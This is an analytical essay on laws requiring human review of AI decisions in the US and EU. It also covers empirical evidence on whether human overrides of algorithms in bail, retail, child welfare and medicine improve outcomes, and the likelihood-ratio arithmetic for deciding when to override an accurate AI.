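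SB 947, which Newsom signed on the same day, regulates employers' use of automated systems more broadly. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) becomes operative on 1 July 2027. Its duty of human review is more demanding than AB 1979's but covers only decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for such a decision, and if it relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if it can't corroborate it, even if nobody has shown that the system was wrong, or if the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. In a legal dispute, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must show that it complied or did not primarily rely on the output.

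However, the required corroboration can be weak, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. If a faulty sensor records a warehouse worker as idle, a supervisor who checks the sensor's log will find support for the mistake. Other acceptable evidence includes personnel files, the employee's work and witness interviews. Any of these would be a better check, but the employer can choose which evidence to use. An earlier draft would have required an independent investigation whenever the output assisted in a decision, according to a California Legislature analysis. The enacted law doesn't define "primarily", and a reviewer could call almost any output "incomplete".

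The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since the end of June 2026, applies only to health insurers' denials of claims and of prior authorisation (advance approval of treatment). Before an insurer denies either on grounds of medical necessity, its medical director must review the case individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The Act does not mention AI, so the duty is the same whether the recommendation comes from a model or a nurse.

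The House version, also published as the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), would have prohibited insurers from using AI to deny claims on medical grounds, and would have made it unprofessional conduct for a clinician to deny a claim without reviewing it individually. The enacted law contains neither provision. The Arizona Senate (2025) also limited the review duty to questions of medical necessity and assigned it only to medical directors.

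An insurer in Arizona can therefore let an AI approve treatment, but not refuse it, without human review. This rule is sensible if a wrong refusal usually harms patients more than a wrong approval. It offers them less protection against a bad override. If an accurate system recommends approval and the medical director disagrees, she may deny the claim after an individual review, and the Act doesn't require her to have evidence that the system was mistaken.

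None of these laws clearly prevents an institution from setting a threshold for overrides. A hospital could train its physicians to override only on clear evidence and require them to write down what the AI missed. Software that prevented a physician from rejecting the AI's diagnosis would be much harder to defend, since she would lose the ability that AB 1979 protects. Requiring a committee's approval is riskier than requiring written reasons, because it might have the same effect as the software if the committee couldn't meet before the patient needed treatment.

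### Liability for following or overriding an AI

A physician can face a negligence claim for following an AI that was wrong or for overriding one that was right. Either claim usually depends mainly on whether she met the standard of care. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) for its August meeting describes that standard as the skill, knowledge and care that reasonably careful physicians ordinarily use in similar circumstances. An AI's track record matters under this standard only if careful physicians would have taken it into account.

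Price, Gerke and Cohen, in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), consider how liability works when an AI recommends an unusual treatment. Suppose the standard dose of a drug is 10 milligrams and the AI recommends 50. If the physician gives 50 and it harms the patient, she may be liable because she departed from standard care. If she gives 10 and the patient dies because the dose was too low, she has probably met the standard of care, even though she overrode a correct recommendation. They conclude that this encourages physicians to use AI mainly to confirm what they already intended to do. The incentive would change if following AI recommendations became ordinary practice.

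Jurors may be less forgiving of overrides than this analysis suggests. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) asked American adults to judge a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, and about 73% did when an AI had found the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, 50% sided with the patient, which was not a statistically clear drop from the result without AI. The pattern was similar in a second case, about a missed cancer. Telling participants the AI's error rate tended to make them more lenient.

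A radiologist who knew these results would have a reason to accept every abnormality an AI flags, because if she dismissed one and missed a disease, the AI's finding could be used against her in a lawsuit. Some patients would then have unnecessary scans and biopsies. The experiment didn't test how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm, because the patient had the disease in both cases. The participants also read only short descriptions and did not deliberate as a jury would.

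An older experiment on treatment suggests that overriding an unusual recommendation protects physicians less than the legal theory implies. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, found that physicians could reduce their liability risk by accepting an AI's advice to provide standard care. When the AI advised nonstandard care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce their risk. Court decisions would be better evidence, but Mello and Guha, in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care AI Tools* (2024), found so few about medical AI that they drew on cases involving other software.

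The patient may also sue the hospital that chose the system or the company that built it. Either might argue that the clinician should have caught the error and that her failure to override was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that breaks the link between the original fault and the harm. According to the California Legislature, a California bill, AB 2575, would have prohibited that defence. It would also have prohibited employers from retaliating against health workers solely for overriding an AI or relying on one. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) notes that workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, so the bill wouldn't have excused a careless override.

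Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed AB 1979. According to Holland & Knight, he objected that the "solely based on" test was impractical and that the labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The second objection is a good one, because the commissioner would have to judge whether a nurse's override of an AI was competent before deciding whether the hospital punished the nurse for the override or for incompetence. But the veto leaves developers free to try the superseding-cause defence. It also leaves clinicians without a specific protection against retaliation, although a hospital that disciplined everyone who disagreed with its AI might be violating AB 1979.

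EU law makes it harder for developers to avoid liability by blaming the clinician. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a software defect and a clinician's mistake both contribute to an injury, the manufacturer remains liable to the patient, though it may be able to recover part of the cost from others. The patient still has to show that the system was defective, and one wrong answer from an AI that is usually right may not be enough to show this.

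### Whether legal oversight can work

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks laws requiring human oversight often make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies. He argues that the policies expect people to notice an algorithm's mistakes and correct them without adding worse ones, which people are mostly unable to do. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a questionable algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision, and can then blame that human when something goes wrong.

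Even Assembly member Mia Bonta, who authored AB 1979, accepts part of this. In a statement that the Medical Board reproduces, she cites a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model. She concludes that a human in the loop "is not a panacea". Yet the bill relies on that safeguard, and its final wording doesn't require the human to use judgment.

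European regulators reply that the law should make oversight effective rather than abandon it. Article 14 requires developers to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, and Article 26 requires reviewers to have competence, training and authority. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor agrees that many common assumptions about human monitors are too optimistic and recommends ways to improve oversight.

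This reply addresses reviewers who fail because they lack time, training or authority. It is less convincing if well-trained reviewers with enough time still can't tell which outputs are wrong, because a legal duty to be effective doesn't give them that ability. It also doesn't fully answer Green's point about legitimacy. Under the GDPR, adding a meaningful human reviewer takes a decision outside Article 22, and under SB 947 an employer may dismiss someone primarily on an automated system's output once a person has corroborated it. If the review doesn't work, the law has permitted the decision without the safeguard that was meant to justify it.

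Green wrote about government algorithms, many of them crude or controversial, and his objection applies differently to an expert AI. If a system makes few mistakes, a reviewer who approves everything lets few mistakes through, and a confident reviewer who overrides often may do more damage. The legitimacy problem can also arise in reverse, since a hospital could use its physicians' authority to defend mistaken overrides that harm patients.

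Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. A private hospital couldn't easily copy the public review, but it could test whether its physicians' overrides improve on the AI's decisions, though neither Article 14 nor AB 1979 requires this.

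## What overrides have done to the quality of decisions

To learn whether its physicians' overrides help patients, a hospital has to compare the decisions they reached with the decisions the AI would have reached alone for the same patients. Suppose that every case has two possible answers and that the AI gets a share $e$ of cases wrong. Reviewers override a share $c$ of its wrong judgments and a share $f$ of its correct ones. Their overrides then change the share of correct decisions by

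$$ec-(1-e)f.$$

If the AI is wrong in 15 of every 100 cases, and reviewers override 40% of its wrong judgments and 5% of its correct ones, they correct 6 cases and spoil about 4. If the AI were wrong in only 3 of every 100 cases, the same reviewers would correct about 1 and spoil about 5. Their skill is unchanged, but the more accurate AI leaves them fewer mistakes to correct and more correct judgments to spoil.

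Many studies instead compare people who use an AI with people who work without one. Suppose clinicians score 70% alone and 77% with an AI that scores 80% by itself. The AI has helped them, but they would have scored three points higher had they always followed it. A study that didn't measure the AI's score alone would show only the gain.

### A retailer that ignored some overrides

The most direct way to test overrides is to follow them in some places and ignore them in others, chosen at random. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes such an experiment at an American retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software forecast demand for each product in each store, using local car registrations, the weather and the product's history, and flagged weak products for removal. The company's buyers overrode more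 than half of these recommendations and kept the products.

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products. Some stores followed the buyers' overrides, while others, chosen at random, ignored them and removed every product the software had flagged. The stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable.

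Within that average, overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for parts in the growth stage, meaning those new to the market. They lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the stock.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think the buyers had information about new parts that the software lacked. A new part has no sales history to forecast from. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealership, so the dealerships' suppliers find out early which parts are failing. The buyers told the researchers they often talked to these suppliers. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't vary what the buyers knew, so it can't confirm that the conversations produced the gain.

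The retailer can tell whether a part is new before anyone overrides the software, so it could let buyers decide about new parts and follow the software on old ones. The older studies of clinicians and formulas offered no comparable way to sort cases in advance. The experiment is less informative about overrides in the other direction, because the buyers were keeping products that the software recommended dropping. They might have been better or worse at spotting a bad product that it recommended keeping.

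### The missing-outcome problem

A court can hardly ignore its judges' decisions in half of its cases, so researchers who study bail have to work from records of what the judges did. Those records show whether defendants released against an algorithm's advice came back for trial, but not what defendants detained against its advice would have done if released.

Researchers can't safely fill the gap by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score. The judge may have detained them because of a warning sign the score left out, in which case they were more dangerous than their scores suggested, or she may have detained them for a bad reason. The same problem arises when an employer rejects an applicant. It is less severe when a doctor sends a patient home without a biopsy, because a missed cancer is often found later.

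Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, show how much comparisons between judges and an algorithm depend on what detained defendants would have done if released, which is unknown. They first assumed that no detained defendant would have missed court or been arrested again, and then that all of them would have. Between these extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

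They also had to separate a judge's skill from her strictness. A judge may override an algorithm because she thinks it has misjudged a defendant, or because she wants to release fewer people in general. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If she releases 85 of every 100 defendants, they ask what would have happened if the algorithm had also released 85, starting with the lowest risk scores. Their measure for judge $j$ is

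$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}.$$

Here $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released, where misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. $M_{s(j)}$ is the rate among those the algorithm would have released, where $s(j)$ is the risk-score cutoff that releases the same share of defendants as the judge did. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order gets a difference of zero. A positive difference means her overrides made the decisions less accurate.

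The court's records give $M_j$ directly. To estimate $M_{s(j)}$, Angelova and colleagues rely on the fact that which judge a defendant gets is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. The calculation works as follows:

- Take all defendants with risk scores at or below some cutoff. These are the people the algorithm would release at that cutoff.
- Suppose one judge released everyone in this group who came before her. The misconduct rate among her defendants would then be a fair estimate for the whole group, including people whom other judges detained.
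- If no judge released quite everyone, plot each judge's release rate in the group against the misconduct rate among those she released. Draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%.
- Repeat this for other cutoffs, until the estimates cover every judge's release rate.

Extending a line beyond the data is risky, but here it usually had to be extended only a short way, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The comparison also assumes that judges pursue only the aim being measured. In this court, the law allowed judges to consider a defendant's characteristics only to the extent that they were relevant to the risk of misconduct.

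### What the bail judges' overrides did

The data came from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States and covered 37,855 cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm was a simple points system based on facts such as age, previous convictions and pending charges. It recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing, so they overrode it in 18% of all cases.

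These overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that nearly 70% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, but this figure is much less precise than the other two, with a standard error of 14 points.

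Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom about 132 committed misconduct. If the 830 had been chosen at random, about 122 would have committed misconduct, and if the algorithm had chosen them, about 112 would have. On these estimates, the defendants the judges detained were safer to release than those they released. The margin of error is wide enough that the two groups may have been equally risky, but even then the judges would have done no better than choosing at random.

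Angelova and colleagues point out that the court could release everyone and still have a lower misconduct rate than the judges achieved. But the number of defendants committing misconduct would rise from about 132 to 147 per 1,000, because more people would be free. The case for following the algorithm doesn't depend on accepting that increase, since the algorithm also does better than the judges when it releases the same share of defendants.

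The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violence, so a greater concern about violent crime than about missed court dates doesn't explain the judges' performance. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the result either, because the more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities in their decisions.

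Luck explained only part of the differences between judges. If a judge's misconduct rate was one point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of her cases, it was about 0.7 points worse on average in the second half. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rank them reliably, so a court that wanted to let only the best 10% override the algorithm would have trouble identifying them.

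### What separated the better judges

To study these differences, Angelova and colleagues put a judge in a low-skill group if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was at least 90%, and in a high-skill group otherwise. The high-skill group may therefore include some judges who didn't beat the algorithm.

Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. Years of experience, a law degree, a past as a prosecutor, gender, race and political party made no detectable difference to which group someone was in. Only a background in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

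High-skill and low-skill judges differed mainly in how they used private information. To show this, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted judges' release decisions from the facts the original algorithm used. High-skill judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, so whatever they added to those facts helped. Low-skill judges' actual decisions were worse than the predicted ones, so these judges would have done better by consistently applying their own usual rule.

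Low-skill judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct, and too little to aggravating factors that pretrial staff had noted. They also overreacted to unrelated cases. After hearing one in which the defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. In a survey about setting money bail, high-skill judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources than low-skill judges did, and less to demographic factors such as race.

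These judges had little chance to learn about defendants in person. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, where the defendant appeared by video for less than five minutes. Their private information was mostly whatever the report contained that the algorithm didn't score. A judge who questions a defendant at length might learn more relevant facts, or just more noise.

In hiring, Angelova and colleagues report that Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who overrode more often made worse hires overall. This is a reason to look closely at managers who override often, but it doesn't prove that overriding caused the worse hires. Managers with weaker applicants might both override more and hire worse people. Among the bail judges, the override rate didn't predict skill. An employer or court would therefore do better to measure the results of overrides than to discourage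 frequent overriding.

### When the algorithm itself was faulty

The bail and retail studies measured overrides of systems that were working as designed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what staff did when a system malfunctioned. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a statistical tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on data such as earlier welfare cases and criminal justice and behavioural health records. If a child's score for predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

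The county later discovered that a software fault had made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from false inputs. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and the corrected scores.

Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score on the screen was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Their decisions changed noticeably after the county introduced the tool, so they hadn't been ignoring it. In a later version of the study under the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller in the workers' decisions than they would have been under the algorithm alone.

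This is good evidence that human judgment can limit the damage from a malfunction, but it doesn't show that workers noticed the malfunction. If the screen shows 19 for a family whose correct score is 12, a worker who listens to the caller and never looks at the screen will probably be less concerned than she would be about a family with a true 19, so she will depart from the false score more often without suspecting a fault. Her judgment is useful because it doesn't depend entirely on the score. She could also consult the underlying records, which may have contained the facts that the faulty queries had turned into zeros.

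The comparison also doesn't show that the workers could make better decisions than the tool when it worked. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed score with the corrected score from the same model, whereas Angelova and colleagues compared decisions with what defendants later did. Hotline workers could have been good at resisting incorrect scores and still have made decisions worse overall by overriding correct ones. Departing from a score wasn't always a mistake either, since the county expected workers to consider other information, such as recent investigations and what the caller said.

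Whether overrides help overall therefore depends partly on how often a system malfunctions. Suppose overrides cause 20 extra mistakes in 1,000 cases where the system works normally, and staff correct half of the 30 other cases affected by a fault. Overrides then prevent 15 mistakes and cause 20. If the fault affected 100 cases and staff still corrected half, overrides would prevent 50 mistakes. A county that can find and repair faults quickly needs this protection less than one that might run a faulty tool for years.

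### Clinicians working with AI

In medicine, it's often easier to find out whether an AI improves clinicians' performance than whether clinicians improve on the AI's. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that AI raised clinicians' performance by seven percentage points in an analysis of 52 studies. But fewer than half of the teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone, and some did worse. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* attributes the analysis to Liu and colleagues, and adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

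The seven-point gain is a good reason to give clinicians an AI, but it doesn't justify their overrides. If clinicians with an AI do better than clinicians alone but no better than the AI alone, patients would on average have done at least as well, by the study's measure, had the clinicians not overridden the AI.

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, on many kinds of task. On average, people and AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. The medical information service epocrates reports that combining them improved results when humans outperformed the model, but not when the model was better. This suggests that overrides are unlikely to improve the decisions of an expert AI, which by definition is at least as good as the specialists reviewing it.

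*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had included and blames the design of the experiments for this pessimistic result. It argues mainly that most of the research paid too little attention to how people learn. This is plausible, since someone new to a system can't know where it tends to fail. But practice alone is not enough, because the bail judges had used risk scores for years and the more experienced ones did no better. The judges also never found out what the people they detained would have done, so the missing outcomes hindered their learning as well as the researchers' measurements.

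Facts that the AI lacks don't automatically improve decisions either. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when they also had contextual information. That fits the evidence from retail. But doctors often depart from simple rules without such an advantage. In a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues, which Angelova and colleagues also cite, measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment didn't justify most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

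Evidence about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, is still thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and included ten. In two of them, clinicians with a model scored about 5 percentage points higher on combined measures of diagnosis and management than clinicians without one. But the predicted range for a new setting ran from about 32 points worse to 41 points better, too wide to guide a hospital. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians working with the model didn't always do better than the model by itself.

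Most research also does not measure patient outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, found that they usually measured short-term task performance. Better performance should help patients, but how much depends on what happens after the diagnosis.

### The Kenyan trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a trial between April and July 2025 in 16 clinics around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private provider. They followed patients for 14 days. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often treat patients without a doctor, entered their notes as usual. For a randomly chosen half of the officers, OpenAI's GPT-4o read the notes in the background and raised an alert if it found a problem. These officers could accept, change or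 ignore its advice.

One officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. An AI alert prompted her to check his heart. She listened with her stethoscope and heard a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She told the story in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). The alert led her to examine the child and find the evidence herself, so she didn't have to decide whether the AI was the better diagnostician.

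Across the trial, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU reports a 23% decrease in failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher in the AI group. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says failures were so rare that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a small one.

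The officers' notes improved more clearly. Expert reviewers who graded 2,000 consultations were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate if the officer had used the AI. Agweyu and colleagues report that a nearly identical tool reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment in an earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025). But the AI prompts officers to fix their notes, so some of the improvement in the notes may not have changed what happened to the patient.

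The trial also recorded how officers responded to red alerts, the most serious warnings. GPT-4o raised one when it classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases.

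The panel considered 716 choices unjustified, but officers rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of those choices came from officers who followed the advice at least partly. Officers therefore seem to have wasted much good advice, often by acting on only some of it. The panel may also have misjudged some choices, because an officer may have known something about the patient that nobody wrote down.

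Agweyu and colleagues tested whether AI advice improved care by clinical officers. Their trial can't show whether the officers' departures from that advice made care better or worse than the AI alone would have, because it had no group of patients for whom the advice automatically took effect.

### From risk scores to current systems

The clearest measurements of overrides come from studies of simple tools, a points system for bail and a demand forecast for car parts. The most relevant trial of a language model used the May 2025 version of GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better. Hospitals considering a 2026 system like MIRA, the diagnostic agent that outscored physicians on simulated patients, have no comparable measurement of overrides. The MIRA study tested the AI and the physicians separately, so it didn't show how physicians would use the power to override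 MIRA.

The tool that did better than the bail judges predicted misconduct about as well as a much more sophisticated machine-learning model, so the judges didn't do worse because the tool was unusually good. Studies of simple tools can therefore be fair evidence about reviewers. The reviewers' weaknesses were inconsistency and attention to irrelevant facts. A more capable system doesn't fix either, and it leaves fewer mistakes for overrides to correct. If reviewers are no better at recognising its mistakes, their overrides are likely to do more harm as the system improves.

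The bail study's figures can't be applied directly to physicians, because bail judges predicted what people would do, while a physician often tries to identify a disease that is already there and can order another test. The share of physicians who would make a diagnostic system worse could be much lower than the bail study's 90% if they override only after checking, or higher if the system is far more accurate than they are.

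The advantage that human reviewers get from private information is the older finding most likely to change. The bail algorithm had no points for notes about mental illness, so skilled judges could add that information. A language model can read the same notes. To improve on current systems, reviewers will therefore need facts that aren't in the record, such as what buyers learn from talking to suppliers or a broken leg that nobody has entered. A system that can ask questions and order tests, as MIRA does, will obtain some of these facts itself.

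Language models will also malfunction differently from the Allegheny tool, which gave false scores because its inputs were false. They can misstate facts even when their inputs are right. Wang and colleagues found factual error rates of about 26% to 36% in documentation that clinicians produced with the help of language models. A reviewer can check a statement such as "no known allergies" against the patient's file without being a better diagnostician than the AI. Her corrections of such errors are likely to be more reliable than overrides based on a different reading of the same facts.

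## Calculating how strong the contrary evidence must be

An AI's track record sets the starting odds that it is wrong in a particular case. If it is right with probability $a$ on similar cases, those odds are $(1-a)/a$. For a system that is right 95% of the time, they are 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19. The reviewer then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of her evidence, $L$, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the AI is wrong than if it is right:

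$$\text{odds that the AI is wrong}=\frac{1-a}{a}\times L.$$

Doctors can use the same rule for test results. The odds of disease after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the test's likelihood ratio (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024, *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*).

Suppose that there are only two possible answers, so the reviewer is right whenever the AI is wrong, and that both kinds of mistake do equal harm. She should then override when the odds exceed 1, which happens when $L$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. For the 95% system, the threshold is 19.

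Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and a decisive fact, such as an old image showing the same shadow unchanged, turns up in 40% of the cases it gets wrong and 0.2% of those it gets right. That fact has a likelihood ratio of 200, so it raises the odds that the AI is wrong from 1:19 to 200:19, a probability of about 91%. A hunch that reviewers have in 30% of the wrong cases and 10% of the right ones has a ratio of only 3, so it raises the probability from 5% to about 14%. The hunch is evidence, but a reviewer who acted on it would replace a correct judgment about six times out of seven.

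The reviewer's own opinion also counts as evidence. In the earlier example of 100 scans, the physician disagreed with 5 of the AI's 10 errors (50%) and 10 of its 90 correct readings (11%), so her disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. The threshold for an AI that is right 90% of the time is 9. She therefore needs further evidence that at least doubles the odds that the AI is wrong in the cases where she already disagrees.

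Reviewers will rarely know these ratios exactly, but a rough estimate can still expose weak evidence. Suppose the AI clears a scan and the physician objects that the patient has a cough. If 80% of the patients whose tumours the AI misses have a cough, but so do 40% of the patients it clears correctly, the ratio is only 2, and the cough is weak evidence that the AI missed a tumour.

### The break-even ratio

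The same arithmetic shows whether a reviewer's overrides help across many cases. In 1,000 cases, a system that is 95% accurate gets 950 right and 50 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors gains 20 correct decisions. If she also overrides 3% of the correct judgments, she loses about 28, so her overrides reduce the total number of correct decisions. If she overrides only 2%, she loses 19, for a net gain of one.

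With $c$ and $f$ again standing for the shares of wrong and correct judgments that she overrides, she breaks even when

$$\frac{c}{f}=\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

For the 95% system this is again 19. The two thresholds match because $c/f$ is the likelihood ratio of her decision to override. The requirement rises steeply as the AI improves:

| AI's accuracy | Likelihood ratio needed | Highest tolerable $f$ if the reviewer catches 40% of errors |
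|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

A reviewer who roughly breaks even may still be making many bad overrides. Suppose she corrects 20 of the AI's errors and spoils 19 of its correct judgments. She relied on documented facts for 12 of the corrections and 2 of the losses, and on hunches for the other 8 corrections and 17 losses. If she stopped acting on hunches, her net gain would rise from 1 to 10.

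### Formal conditions for synergy

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) ask when a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone, which they call "synergy". They label each case with three digits that show, in order, whether the human's first judgment, the AI's judgment and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). In a 101 case, the human was right and overrode an AI that was wrong. In a 010 case, the human was wrong and overrode an AI that was right.

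Suppose that the AI is more accurate than the human and that the final decision never departs from an answer they agree on. Campagner and colleagues prove that synergy then occurs if and only if

$$\Pr(101)>\Pr(010).$$

This is the break-even test in different notation, since $\Pr(101)$ equals $(1-a)c$ and $\Pr(010)$ equals $af$. They also prove a general version, in which people may reject an answer that they and the AI both gave. There, the final decisions must correct more mistakes than they add, compared with the AI alone and with the human alone.

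They then applied the theory to seven studies in which clinicians made a judgment, saw an AI's advice and made a final decision. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time, which puts the break-even ratio at about 4. Their final decisions corrected 66% of the AI's errors (203 cases) and overturned 20% of its correct answers (249 cases), a ratio of 3.3. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 76% for their first judgments and 80% for the AI.

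In four of the seven studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians' final decisions were less accurate than the AI alone. In the other three, the clinicians were already slightly more accurate than the AI, and their decisions with its help were more accurate than either alone. None of the seven therefore shows clinicians improving on an expert AI. However, the sample is small and uneven, and five of the studies used simulated AI.

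In Campagner and colleagues' counts from the four studies without synergy, clinicians who were right at first stuck to their judgment against a wrong AI in 86% of cases. But clinicians who were wrong at first also stuck to theirs against a correct AI in 66% of cases, so their persistence was only weak evidence that they were right. The researchers blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest a different problem, since clinicians seldom gave in when they should have resisted.

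### When one mistake is worse than the other

A missed tumour usually does more harm than an unnecessary follow-up scan, so the threshold should depend on which mistake the override risks. Let $M$ be the extra harm of leaving a wrong AI judgment in place and $F$ the extra harm of a false override. The reviewer should override when the chance that the AI is wrong, multiplied by $M$, is greater than the chance that it is right, multiplied by $F$. In terms of the likelihood ratio, this means

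$$L>\frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{F}{M}.$$

Suppose that missing a tumour is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up. If the AI clears a scan but the physician suspects a tumour, the required ratio falls from 19 to 1.9, so the hunch with a ratio of 3 is enough. If the AI flags a tumour but she wants to send the patient home, the required ratio rises to 190, which the decisive fact with a ratio of 200 only slightly exceeds.

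Both figures assume that the AI is right 95% of the time whichever answer it gives. That is often untrue in screening, where so few people have the disease that many flags may be false alarms. A hospital should use the AI's track record for the kind of answer it gave, because a single overall figure could make flags too hard to override and clearances too easy.

Doctors make similar judgments about treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* notes that they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but want to be nearly certain that a suspicious lung lesion is cancer before starting chemotherapy. The threshold also depends on the patient. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill.

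Often nobody can put a number on the harms. Nixon and colleagues suggest working backwards from the probability to the ratio of harms at which the decision would change. They describe a healthy 40-year-old woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms of infection, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics are worthwhile only if failing to treat her would be at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. Nixon and colleagues think it would not be, so they recommend waiting.

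Suppose a reviewer, after taking her hunch into account, thinks there is a 14% chance that the AI is wrong. She should override it only if letting a wrong judgment stand would be more than about six times as bad as overriding a correct one. She may be able to tell whether it would be, even if she can't measure either harm.

### Why a pause needs less evidence

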